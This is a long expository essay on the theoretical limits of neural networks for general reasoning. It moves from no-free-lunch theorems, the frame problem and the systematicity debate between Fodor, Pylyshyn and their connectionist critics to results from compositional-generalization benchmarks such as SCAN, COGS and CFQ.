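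Exactness is also hard to sustain over a long computation. A model that gets each step right 99.99 percent of the time will finish 10,000 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time, unless it can detect and correct its errors.

### Which rule will a network learn?

The proofs about transformers show that good weights exist, but training has to find them from a finite number of examples. A theorem seems to show that no method can do this in general.

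Suppose fruit can be large or small, red or green, and hard or soft. That makes eight kinds, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about which kinds are safe to eat. After a learner has tasted six kinds, four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the remaining two. Whatever the learner predicts about those two kinds, it will be right about both under one rule, right about one under two rules, and wrong about both under the last. On average it gets one out of two right, the same as by tossing a coin. David Wolpert proved more generally in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) that every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible rules. Researchers call such results *no-free-lunch theorems*.

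At its strongest, the theorem means that no learning method is a universal instrument, because a method that does better than chance in some possible worlds must do worse in others. But the theorem's average counts every rule equally, and almost all rules have no pattern. With 100 yes-or-no features instead of three, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules. Programs of up to a million bits can express fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ of them, a tiny share. A learner that favours rules with short programs therefore does badly mainly in worlds where neither people nor machines could learn anything.

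Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real data and neural networks share this preference for simplicity. They found that even language models with random weights tend to produce simple sequences. This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee success on any particular problem. For example, the function x² has a very short formula, but a ReLU network still continues it in a straight line beyond its training range. To generalize well, a network has to favour the kind of simplicity found in the world.

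*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues, presents a more recent proof about human-like AI. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour, and who may use any learning method. She only has to find, in a reasonable time, a program of limited size that behaves like a human slightly more often than chance. They prove that no method can do this in general, unless a widely held conjecture about hard computational problems is false.

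The proof shows that such a method would solve another problem that is known to be hard. In that problem, we are given examples and promised that either some small program fits them perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance, and we must decide which is true. We could run the engineer's method on the examples and test the program it returned on some new ones. If the program beat chance, we would know that the first case was true. Since a quick solution to this problem would give quick solutions to a vast range of others, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer's method can't exist. They add that the conditions in the story are much easier than those real engineers face.

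Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, but engineers only need one that works for the human pattern. Some simple rules are impossible to learn in practice. For example, a short program can encrypt messages with a secret key, and if the cipher is good, no practical method can predict its output from examples. But it doesn't follow that human behaviour is also impossible to learn. Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the particular preferences that a learning system starts with.

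This objection seems to refute the claim that the theorem rules out human-like AI. Language models are better evidence than children that human behaviour can be learned from examples, because evolution shaped children's brains before they began learning. The theorem's bar for success is only just above chance, and language models predict what people write far better than that, so human writing, at least, doesn't look like one of the hard cases. We don't know how much of the rest of human behaviour is as easy to learn, and the theorem can't settle it.

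### Finding what is relevant

Even a system that knows everything it needs faces the frame problem. Wheeler illustrates it with a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch its power source from a room that also contains a bomb. It knows that the power source is on a wagon, so it pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too and destroys the robot. The designers then build a robot that checks every side effect of a plan before acting. It never moves, because it is still working through consequences such as the change in the number of objects in the room.

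Jerry Fodor described the problem as putting a "frame" around the beliefs that a new piece of information might force us to revise. Giving the robot rules of thumb about what matters leads to a regress, because it needs further rules to work out which of those rules matter now, and so on. The robot also can't check every belief for relevance, because going through all of them is the difficulty it was meant to avoid.

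Special-purpose mechanisms avoid the frame problem. Wheeler describes Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket looking for a mate. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the singing male, and she turns that way. The nerve cells between her ears and legs respond only to the rhythm of her own species' song, so she never has to decide that other sounds are irrelevant. But a cricket can't do much else. This leaves Wheeler with a dilemma, since general-purpose reason runs into the frame problem and special-purpose mechanisms alone don't explain how people cope with so many situations.

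Attention in a transformer scores the relevance of every earlier word, so it doesn't need the search that the dilemma assumes a general-purpose mechanism must perform. For each word, the network computes a list of numbers q that represents what to look for, and for each earlier word a list k that represents what that word provides. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the relevance score as q · k / √d, where d is the length of the lists and q · k is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The network then turns each score s into a share by dividing eˢ by the sum of eˢ over all the scores.

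Suppose a robot has three notes: the bomb is on the wagon, the wagon is red, and the room has four walls. If they scored 4, 1 and 0 while the robot was planning to move the wagon, their shares of attention would be about 94, 5 and 2 percent. Real networks score individual words, and do this many times in every layer. The network scores everything in view at once, using weights adjusted by training, so no separate rule chooses which rules to apply. It also doesn't need to search a list of beliefs to use knowledge stored in the weights themselves.

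This is an advance on the robots in Dennett's story, and it weakens one side of Wheeler's dilemma. But the scores depend on training, so a network may overlook the one detail that matters in an unusual situation because that detail rarely mattered in its training data. The problem of search has become a problem of generalization. The search problem also partly remains in agents that keep more notes than a model can read at once, because the harness has to choose which notes to load and can easily leave out the one that matters.

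### A world that doesn't repeat itself

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think no amount of training could produce general AI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* roughly as follows. The human brain is a complex system. The only way to engineer an intelligence like ours is to imitate the brain's workings in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. Such models are impossible for complex systems, so general AI is impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is.

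Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if, among other things, its behaviour depends on more than its last few steps and its past averages are a poor guide to what it will do next. The errors of any approximate model of such a system grow exponentially. This problem is most serious for machine learning when they apply the argument to language and to life in general. Training assumes that the examples resemble later cases, but they write that in conversation "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

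Rapaport answers that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that general AI is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. A proof that something can't be computed has to derive a contradiction from the assumption that it can, as Turing did, and they offer no such proof. Unlike perpetual motion, general AI would not break known laws of physics. Rapaport also argues that general AI doesn't need to imitate the brain, only to reproduce what intelligence does, within the range of ability found among people. Landgrebe and Smith demand more than this from self-driving cars, for instance, by requiring the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers don't have.

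These replies are convincing, and events have strengthened them. Nobody built language models by modelling the brain. Landgrebe and Smith also thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data for a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole, but language models now sustain long and varied conversations. The exponential growth of errors matters less than it seems because people and machines can make new observations and correct their predictions. A driver predicts only the next few seconds of traffic, sees what happens and corrects herself. Weather forecasters deal with a complex system in the same way, by adding new measurements every few hours.

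The objection about training data is harder to dismiss. Life produces situations that no earlier sample represents, and a system that misunderstands what it sees won't be helped by looking again. Rapaport himself doubted in 2023 that statistical learning would be enough without hand-written programs for things like common sense. But people also learn from a limited past and meet situations unlike anything in it. They often manage because the new situation contains familiar parts arranged in a new way, much as a new sum contains familiar digits.

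## What is systematicity, and why was it held against neural networks?

People recombine familiar parts when they use language. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl", for example, also understands "the girl loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to understand or think one thing comes with the ability to understand or think its structural variants. They used it to argue against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple connected units.

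Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to rest their case on systematicity rather than productivity, because systematicity doesn't depend on any claim about infinity. Nobody ever produces infinitely many sentences, so productivity is a claim about what people could do with unlimited time and memory. Two leading connectionists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, did not accept that claim, and pointed out how badly people cope with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people have no trouble with other nested sentences, like the one about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat.

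If you learned English from an enormous phrase book, you could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because you can learn any entry without the others. Systematicity rules out this kind of gap, and nobody knows their native language this way. A person can still know the word "cat" but not "deciduous conifer", so systematicity concerns how words combine, not vocabulary.

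Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim from language to thought, arguing that understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses. They also extended it to inference. In their view, someone who concludes from "John and Mary went to the store" that John went to the store will draw the same conclusion when the sentence names three people. They were even "prepared to bet" that animals are systematic, so that an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

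### Symbols that contain their parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that only a *classical architecture* could explain this, meaning one in which complex representations contain their parts as symbols and processes operate on that structure. They describe a simple machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q ("P and Q") appears on its tape. This works however long P and Q are, because the operation depends only on the form of the expression.

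A simple network can draw the same inference using a unit labelled "A&B" that, when active, excites another labelled "A". The network would run the same way without these labels, and the "A&B" unit has no part that stands for A. Similarly, a single unit could represent "John loves Mary" even if nothing in the network represents John. "Mary loves John" would need another unit, and nothing in the design ensures that the network has one.

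Connectionists had suggested representing a sentence with several units, such as "John-as-subject", "loves" and "Mary-as-object". Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that this fails when two sentences are joined, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same six units as "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". More specific units would remove the ambiguity, but then the network would need about as many units as the language has sentences.

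### A list that gives every right answer

A small language has two names, a and b, and one verb, R, which form four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. One machine stores the two names and the rule that a sentence is a name, then R, then a name. Another stores a list of the four sentences. Both correctly answer whether any given string is a sentence, so no question about this language would tell them apart.

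Only the rule explains why the four sentences go together. If we delete the name b from the first machine, it loses three sentences. If we add a name c, it gains five that nobody entered: aRc, cRa, bRc, cRb and cRc. The list contains both aRb and bRa only because someone wrote both down. We could just as easily have written any of 2⁴ = 16 lists, and half of them contain one of those two sentences without the other. With ten names there are 45 pairs of different names, and only one list in 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, contains either both sentences or neither for every pair. If minds were like lists, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that people are systematic.

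Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the connectionist reply that brains happen to be networks in which every unit for aRb comes with a unit for bRa. They objected that this merely stipulates the pairing, whereas a theory has to provide a mechanism that ensures it. Perfectly systematic behaviour in a network is therefore not enough to meet their challenge, which is to explain systematicity.

This matters in practice. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, a language of the same form has 100 million sentences, and nobody will test them all. Unless we know how a system produces its answers, we can infer little from good results on a sample about how it will handle kinds of sentence that the sample left out.

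### Failing to explain, or merely implementing

The whole argument runs as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic.
2. A classical architecture explains this, because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" consist of the same symbols and the same processes apply to both.
3. A network whose units have no parts can represent either thought without the other, so its design doesn't explain systematicity.
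4. Engineers can arrange a network so that it works as a classical machine, but then the classical design does the explaining and the network is only the hardware.
5. So connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or offers no alternative to the classical theory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as hardware. They compared this to geology, where studying molecules doesn't replace theories about rocks and rivers.

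This is a large concession on the question of general reasoning, because a network that implements a classical machine can do whatever that machine can do. Even if every step of the argument is sound, networks may still be able to reason generally. The argument shows only that a network that reasons systematically must be organized in a certain way, and that psychologists should describe that organization rather than the units.

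Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. They examined networks in which each concept has its own unit, found that these cannot handle structure, and asserted that the same is true when a concept is a pattern across many units. Their conclusion would then apply to every possible network, including those that implement classical machines, which everyone agrees can handle structure. The conclusion is therefore false, so one of the steps must be wrong. A defender could make an exception for classical implementations, but would then have to show why it doesn't exempt other networks too.

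Chalmers argued that the case against neural networks wrongly extended a limitation of single units to patterns of units. If one unit always stands for John, another for loves and a third for Mary, the same three units are on for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". A pattern across many units can change with John's role in the sentence, so it can represent who loves whom.

### Binding names to roles

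Paul Smolensky worked out a way to do this called the *tensor product*, which *Language of Thought* (Aydede 1997) explains. The network has a list of numbers for each word and one for each role in the sentence. It binds each word to its role by multiplying the two lists, then adds up the results.

Suppose the lists are John = (3, 1), Mary = (1, 2), lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1). To bind a name to a role, we multiply each number in the name by each number in the role:

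John as lover: (3×1, 3×1, 1×1, 1×1) = (3, 3, 1, 1)

Mary as loved: (1×1, 1×(−1), 2×1, 2×(−1)) = (1, −1, 2, −2)

"John loves Mary" is represented by the sum, (4, 2, 3, −1). The same procedure gives (4, −2, 3, 1) for "Mary loves John", so the network can tell the sentences apart. If it had only added the names, both sentences would have been (4, 3).

To find out who the lover is, we take the numbers two at a time, multiply each pair by the lover role (1, 1), add, and divide by 2:

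(4×1 + 2×1) / 2 = 3 and (3×1 + (−1)×1) / 2 = 1

The result is (3, 1), which is John. Mary drops out because multiplying the two roles together gives 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. We divide by 2 because multiplying the lover role by itself gives 1×1 + 1×1 = 2.

The same operation binds any name to any role, so a network that represents aRb this way can also represent bRa, aRa and bRb. It can also use a whole sentence as a filler in a larger sentence. This is much better than a list, where someone has to enter each combination separately.

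In reply, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin proposed that a symbol is a classical part of a larger one only if it is present whenever the larger one is. The list (3, 1) for John appears nowhere in (4, 2, 3, −1). They argued that absent parts cannot cause anything, so later processing cannot respond to them. Smolensky's network can first recover the list for John and then process it, but a network that always had to take sentences apart before using them would work much like a classical machine.

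### Changing a sentence without taking it apart

Chalmers tested whether a network could use the structure directly. His sentences, such as "John loves Michael", had five possible words in each of three positions, which gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. One network learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers and to recover the sentence from them. A second network learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into the 13 numbers for its passive, "Michael is loved by John". After training on 75 pairs, it was right on all 50 remaining active sentences, without ever extracting the names.

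A table of the 75 training pairs would not have helped with the other 50, so the second network had picked up something about the structure. This result is a direct counterexample to the claim that a process can respond only to parts that are explicitly present. It is weak evidence about learning, because the compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, which made the test sentences new only to the second network, and because every sentence had the same simple form. Chalmers noted that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive, and he presented the experiment only as proof that such a network can exist.

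Aydede thinks that networks like these, if they work, still belong to the classical family. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a classical system requires structured representations and processes that respond to the structure. It doesn't require the parts of a representation to sit side by side, as letters do on a page. On this view, the two camps were arguing partly over a label. That seems right, and it explains why so little evidence could settle the dispute. As of 1994, according to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that a network had explained systematicity without being classical. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still argued that Smolensky's solution didn't work.

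### Classical machines can have gaps too

Fodor and McLaughlin also had a reply that doesn't depend on labels. They argued that even if some networks are systematic, connectionists have to explain why minds *must* be. Smolensky could wire a network so that it represents aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but he could equally wire one that links aRb to something unrelated. Hadley, of Simon Fraser University, doubted that any existing network would meet this objection if it was correct.

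Chalmers answered that a human brain would also lose its systematicity if someone wired it differently, yet nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. He thought the issue was whether normal development reliably produces the right wiring. He admitted that connectionists had no account of that development, because psychologists understood it poorly.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that classical symbol systems don't make systematicity necessary. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a symbol machine that writes "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane" but none of the reverse sentences. The machine isn't systematic, even though its sentences contain their parts as symbols and get their meanings from those parts.

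The four-sentence language shows how this can happen. Suppose the rule is "a, then R, then any name". A machine with this rule builds its sentences from symbols, but it produces only aRa and aRb. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation works only if both positions accept the same names. This is true of English, and they cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never treat noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. But this finding about children doesn't follow from the idea that thoughts consist of symbols.

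Aizawa argued that classical and connectionist theories both need an extra assumption to explain systematicity, just as Ptolemy's astronomy needed one to explain why Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre, so he had to add an assumption that tied the two planets to the Sun. In Copernicus's system, they orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they can never appear opposite it.

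Eponon and colleagues apply this to current AI. They regard chain of thought and training on human feedback as Ptolemaic additions, and blame the design of the networks for failures to combine familiar parts. But Aizawa's argument gives no reason to single out networks. If neither kind of design guarantees systematicity, we cannot predict which systems will fail from the lack of a guarantee. It means only that something else, such as evolution or learning, has to select the systematic arrangement from those the design allows.

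For trained networks, training is therefore the natural place to look for a source of systematicity. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni took this route in 2023 and claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. A network's design can still help. A transformer applies the same weights to a word wherever it appears in the input, so what it learns about "John" as a subject is at least available when "John" is an object. A network with separate weights for each position would have to learn the same things separately for each one.

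### Who decides what counts as an explanation?

Some critics thought the terms of the debate were unfair from the start. Matthews (1994), in *Three-concept monte*, argued that Fodor and his allies accept only the kind of explanation that classical models can give. He saw no reason yet to think connectionists must fail if they insist on a different standard. Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's case for the classical theory was an invalid inference to the best explanation, and that their case for its incompatibility with connectionism begged the question. But Antony accepted that explaining systematicity was an important challenge for connectionists.

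Matthews has a point, though Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that correct behaviour alone explains nothing, as the list of four sentences shows. They were wrong to expect the architecture to provide the whole explanation. By that standard, Aizawa's machine counts against their own account too. A fairer standard would also admit facts about how a system learns, and networks can compete under that standard.

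Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, doubted that structure was the real disagreement, since connectionists had made many attempts to represent it. They thought the dispute was over whether we can specify how people think without considering the hardware. In one of their examples, a program adds two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and adding it to the first. Given enough time, this works on any hardware, but adding a million to a million would take a million steps. Neurons are so slow that, on a common estimate, the brain has time for only about 100 successive steps in a second, yet most people can do this sum in less than that. The hardware therefore rules out some programs as theories of the mind.

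Their other example is closer to general reasoning. Fred walks past the window at nine every morning to buy a newspaper, so when we see him, we conclude he is about to buy one. We don't conclude this on Christmas Day, or if he is being mugged or already reading *The Times*. A classical program would need rules to cover an endless list of such exceptions. In a network that represents similar things by similar patterns, some of this generalization is automatic. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the same weight changes make it more likely to predict that gorillas do too.

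In 1990 this was mostly a promise, and Chater and Oaksford called the networks of the time embryonic. Language models have since fulfilled much of it. GPT-4o made an everyday inference of this kind about the toilet roll on the sloping table, without being given a list of exceptions.

### How systematic are people?

The argument also depends on the premise that human thought is systematic, which some critics denied. McLaughlin (2009) reports in *Systematicity redux* that others claimed not to understand it. He thinks the premise is obviously true once it is clearly defined, and it is for simple cases: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. But although anyone can think that John drank the water, it is less clear that there is a thought that the water drank John. If there isn't, systematicity has limits that depend on meaning as well as structure. If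 we say there is because we can put the words in that order, we come close to making the premise true by definition.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are, and they discussed idioms such as "kicked the bucket", whose meaning doesn't come from the usual meanings of its words. They presented their claim about animals as a bet. Chater and Oaksford argued that no existing system of logic captured more than a tiny part of the inferences people make in experiments. If so, people don't always treat arguments of the same logical form alike, even when they understand every sentence in them.

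Even so, people plainly recombine words and ideas on a vast scale rather than relying on a phrase book of memorized sentences, and any theory of the mind has to account for that. But the argument that networks fail because their design allows gaps in this ability works only if human thought has almost none, and that is much less certain.

### One ingredient of general reasoning

A system that recombines its parts doesn't need a separate disposition for every sentence, just as a system that uses the carry rule doesn't need a separate entry for every sum. But systematicity is far from enough for general reasoning. The machine that stores two names and a rule is perfectly systematic but understands nothing about the world. The tape machine that writes P whenever it finds P&Q can't recognize that Fred is being mugged. Chalmers lists perception, categorization, memory, attention and judgements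 of similarity among the abilities that depend relatively little on combining parts. A general reasoner would need at least some of these to work out what kind of situation it was in.

It is harder to say whether a general reasoner must be systematic. A system that could not recombine what it has learned could hardly deal with an open-ended range of situations, for the same reason that Block's table could not hold a long conversation. But a general reasoner doesn't have to be systematic without exception. A person who had trouble with a few odd sentence patterns could still plan a journey or find the fault in an argument, and we should allow a network similar lapses. The number of gaps and where they occur matter, and researchers can find this out only by testing networks on combinations that were not in their training data.

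## Can networks trained on some combinations handle new ones?

*Compositional generalization* means handling new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers usually test for it by training a small network from scratch on an artificial language, so that they know exactly which combinations were in the training data, and then giving it new ones.

### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known of these tests, SCAN. A network reads a command in simplified English and writes out the matching actions. For example, it should turn "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into:

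LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

Here "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" means doing something three times. The language has only 13 words, which form 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and dominated machine translation in those days. They held back different commands in each experiment:

| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
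|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only on its own | 1.2% |

On the random split, one network got about 93 percent right after training on only 4 percent of the commands, so it can't have memorized whole commands. But nearly all the shorter phrases in the test commands had appeared in training, and the network mostly had to join them in new pairs. Its trouble with longer commands came partly from ending its output too early. When Lake and Baroni made the best network continue to the right length, its accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent.

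The network had been trained on "jump" thousands of times and could carry out "run twice" and "walk twice", yet it could not carry out "jump twice". Its representations of "run" and "look" were similar, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15, so nothing the network had learned about other verbs carried over. It did better with "turn left" because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", from which the network learned how to use it. Once training included 32 different combinations with "jump", the best network got 88.4 percent of the others right. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would not need to see any such combinations first.

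Even the networks that succeeded had strange gaps in what they could do. One network that had learned "turn left" as a standalone command could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that people's understanding doesn't have gaps like this.

### Questions and sentences

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. Each action in an answer depends little on the other actions, so a simple network can do well without combining much. Two later tests more closely resembled ordinary language.

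Daniel Keysers and colleagues introduced the CFQ test in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). The network has to translate a question into a database query. One example, given in the follow-up *-CFQ* (2020), is "Which art director of Stepping Sisters 1932 was a parent of Imre Sándorházi?" A program generated the questions from known rules, so Keysers and colleagues could count how often each rule and each combination occurred. They divided the questions so that the individual rules were about equally common in training and testing, while the combinations differed as much as possible. The more the combinations differed between training and testing, the worse all the networks did. This difference accounted for 81 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy.

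In the COGS benchmark, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, a network translates an English sentence into a logical formula that records who did what to whom. Some test sentences put a familiar word in a new role. In training, "hedgehog" is always the subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". Others put a whole type of phrase in a new role. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur in training only as objects, but the test includes "The pizza in the oven burned". Transformers scored 96 to 99 percent on ordinary new sentences but only 16 to 35 percent on the new combinations, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026).

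### How the scores rose

In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised the overall COGS score from 35 to 81 percent, mainly by changing ordinary settings such as how long training lasts and how the network encodes word positions. But 18 of the 21 kinds of test case in COGS only put a known word in a new role, so a network can score 81 percent without getting any new phrase structures right.

Other researchers built the structure into the system. In 2023, Tim Klinger and colleagues got perfect scores on several such tests with a design that combines networks with explicit grammar rules. Because people supplied the grammar, the scores are weak evidence of what a network can pick up from data.

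A third approach used language models. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues showed a model how to break a SCAN command into shorter ones, solve those first and build up the answer from them. With 14 worked examples in its input, the model scored at least 99 percent on every split, including the one with longer commands. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting scored 16 percent on longer commands. Andrew Drozdov and colleagues adapted the method to CFQ. Again, people had worked out how to divide the problems, but the model divided each new one itself.

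### Variety matters more than quantity

For several years, transformers seemed unable to handle the new phrase structures in COGS. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, suspected that the training data was the cause. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: a name, a simple phrase such as "a cat", and a longer one such as "a cat on a mat". They added more kinds to the training data, nearly all of which could be subjects or objects, but never included the combination they were testing. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

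| Training sentences | Accuracy on subjects like "the pizza in the oven" |
|---|---|
| The original three kinds of noun phrase, with 60% more sentences | 1.7% |
| Adding phrases like "a dog eating a bone" | 16.8% |
| Adding adjectives | 26.0% |
| Adding relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Adding plurals | 69.3% |
| Adding other verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Adding two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

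The first row rules out the simplest explanation, because more sentences of the old kinds made no difference. The tenses are also a useful check because they add no new kind of noun phrase, and the small gain from them is well within the variation between training runs.

Arkil Patel and colleagues had found something similar for SCAN in 2022. They added new verbs that behaved like "walk" and "run", and networks then handled "jump" almost perfectly. Moisio and colleagues trained networks on 120 versions of SCAN and found that a new sentence structure was no harder than a new verb, provided the training data had similar variety in each. This is good evidence against a built-in weakness of transformers. But added variety did not solve SLOG, a harder relative of COGS, where their additions raised average accuracy only from 27.7 to 47.7 percent.

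These results also complicate the conclusion drawn from CFQ. Adding variety to the training data makes its combinations differ more from those in the test, so the task should get harder by the CFQ measure, but it got easier in the SCAN experiments. The measure seems to predict difficulty when researchers make the test more unusual, but not when they make the training data more varied.

### When does size help?

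*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes early experiments, from 2022, in which larger language models did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse, after fine-tuning on tasks like CFQ. Larger models did do better when the models worked from examples in the input instead, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, got a more hopeful result with ordinary networks. Each task combined a few modules from a fixed stock. There are 906,192 ways to choose six modules from 32, so learning every combination separately soon becomes impractical. With more training tasks and larger sizes, the networks learned to handle combinations left out of training. The number of training combinations they needed grew more slowly than the total number of combinations. Redhardt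 and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate a whole family of such tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, so for a large family the general solution is far smaller than a memorized one.

But the training combinations had to cover the space well enough. A network can't use a module that never appeared in training, and it tends to fail if one group of modules never occurs together with the rest, which was roughly the situation with "jump".

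Scaling up without adding variety helps much less. *COGITAO* (2025), which tests networks on visual puzzles, found no significant improvement on new combinations when the networks grew from 1 million to 25 million weights with the same amount of training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount and diversity of image models' training data separately and found that diversity drove the gains. All these networks except the pretrained ones are tiny by current standards, so the figures don't transfer to leading models. But the pattern is consistent, and it suggests that large models benefit partly because their enormous training sets are also very varied.

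### New recipes for old functions

Some new combinations don't test whether a network can combine steps. Suppose a network has learned to sort the letters of a word and then pick out the most frequent one. For "banana", sorting gives "aaabnn" and the answer is "a". If a test reverses the two steps, the network has to pick out "a" and then sort it. Sorting a single letter changes nothing, so a network that has learned to find the most frequent letter will pass.

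In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens on a large scale. They trained small transformers on sequences of simple functions and tested them on other sequences. Networks that gave only the final answer got 70 percent right when every test sequence computed the same thing, at least approximately, as some training sequence, and 4 percent when none did. With functions that scramble the alphabet at random, where such equivalents practically never occur, these networks scored zero even on sequences of two functions.

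In the same experiment, networks that had learned to write out the intermediate results stayed close to perfect. This makes sense because each step applies one familiar function to a string of letters. Most leading language models now write out their reasoning, so the zero is weak evidence of what they can do on problems they can work through.

Both kinds of network still lost accuracy steadily as the test put functions in positions where those functions had seldom appeared in training. Writing out the steps also worked less well on sequences much shorter or longer than those in training.

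Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect when Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, predicted the output of computer programs. Further training on some programs helped substantially with others that computed the same function in a different way, but only slightly with programs that computed something new. Real programs differ in many ways at once, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, but it should make us suspicious of any high score on "unseen" combinations.

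### What happens inside

Networks that generalize well appear to separate a task into its parts. Redhardt and colleagues could recover these parts from a network's internal activity with a simple linear formula whenever the network handled new combinations. In one version, the network received only examples of a task's inputs and outputs. The formula could not recover the parts from those raw examples but recovered them well from the network's third layer, so the network had evidently identified them.

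An and Du tried to turn this idea into a prediction. If a network treats "twice" consistently, the same operation should turn its representation of "jump" into that of "jump twice" and its representation of "walk" into that of "walk twice". They measured how far small transformers departed from this ideal. When they varied the amount of random noise in the training commands, this measure accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on longer commands. Training the networks to depart less from the ideal also improved their accuracy slightly.

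This finding seems too weak to build much on. Accuracy changed only from about 47 to 42 percent over the whole range of noise. An and Du also define the representation of "jump twice" as the average of the representations of its two words, so their probes mainly have to learn to take an average. This does little to show how the network works out what "jump twice" means.

A network can also contain the right information and still give the wrong answer. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether open language models from 2023 and 2024 could infer, for example, that a small elephant is an animal but not a small animal, and that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat isn't. All the models contained signals relevant to the right answers, but their answers were erratic. One Llama 2 model's score on one task fell from 78 to 18 out of 100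 after it was trained to follow instructions. Part of that drop may reflect how the model phrased its answers, and Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that finding information in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

To find out which mechanisms a network uses, researchers have to interfere with its parts. The clearest mechanism they have traced this way is the *induction head*, a pair of attention steps that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains the made-up words "dax wug" and later "dax" again. An early layer attaches a record of the previous word, "dax", to "wug". When the network reaches the second "dax", a later layer finds the position with the matching record and copies the word there, "wug", as the next word. The network doesn't need training on that pair, because the same matching works for any two words.

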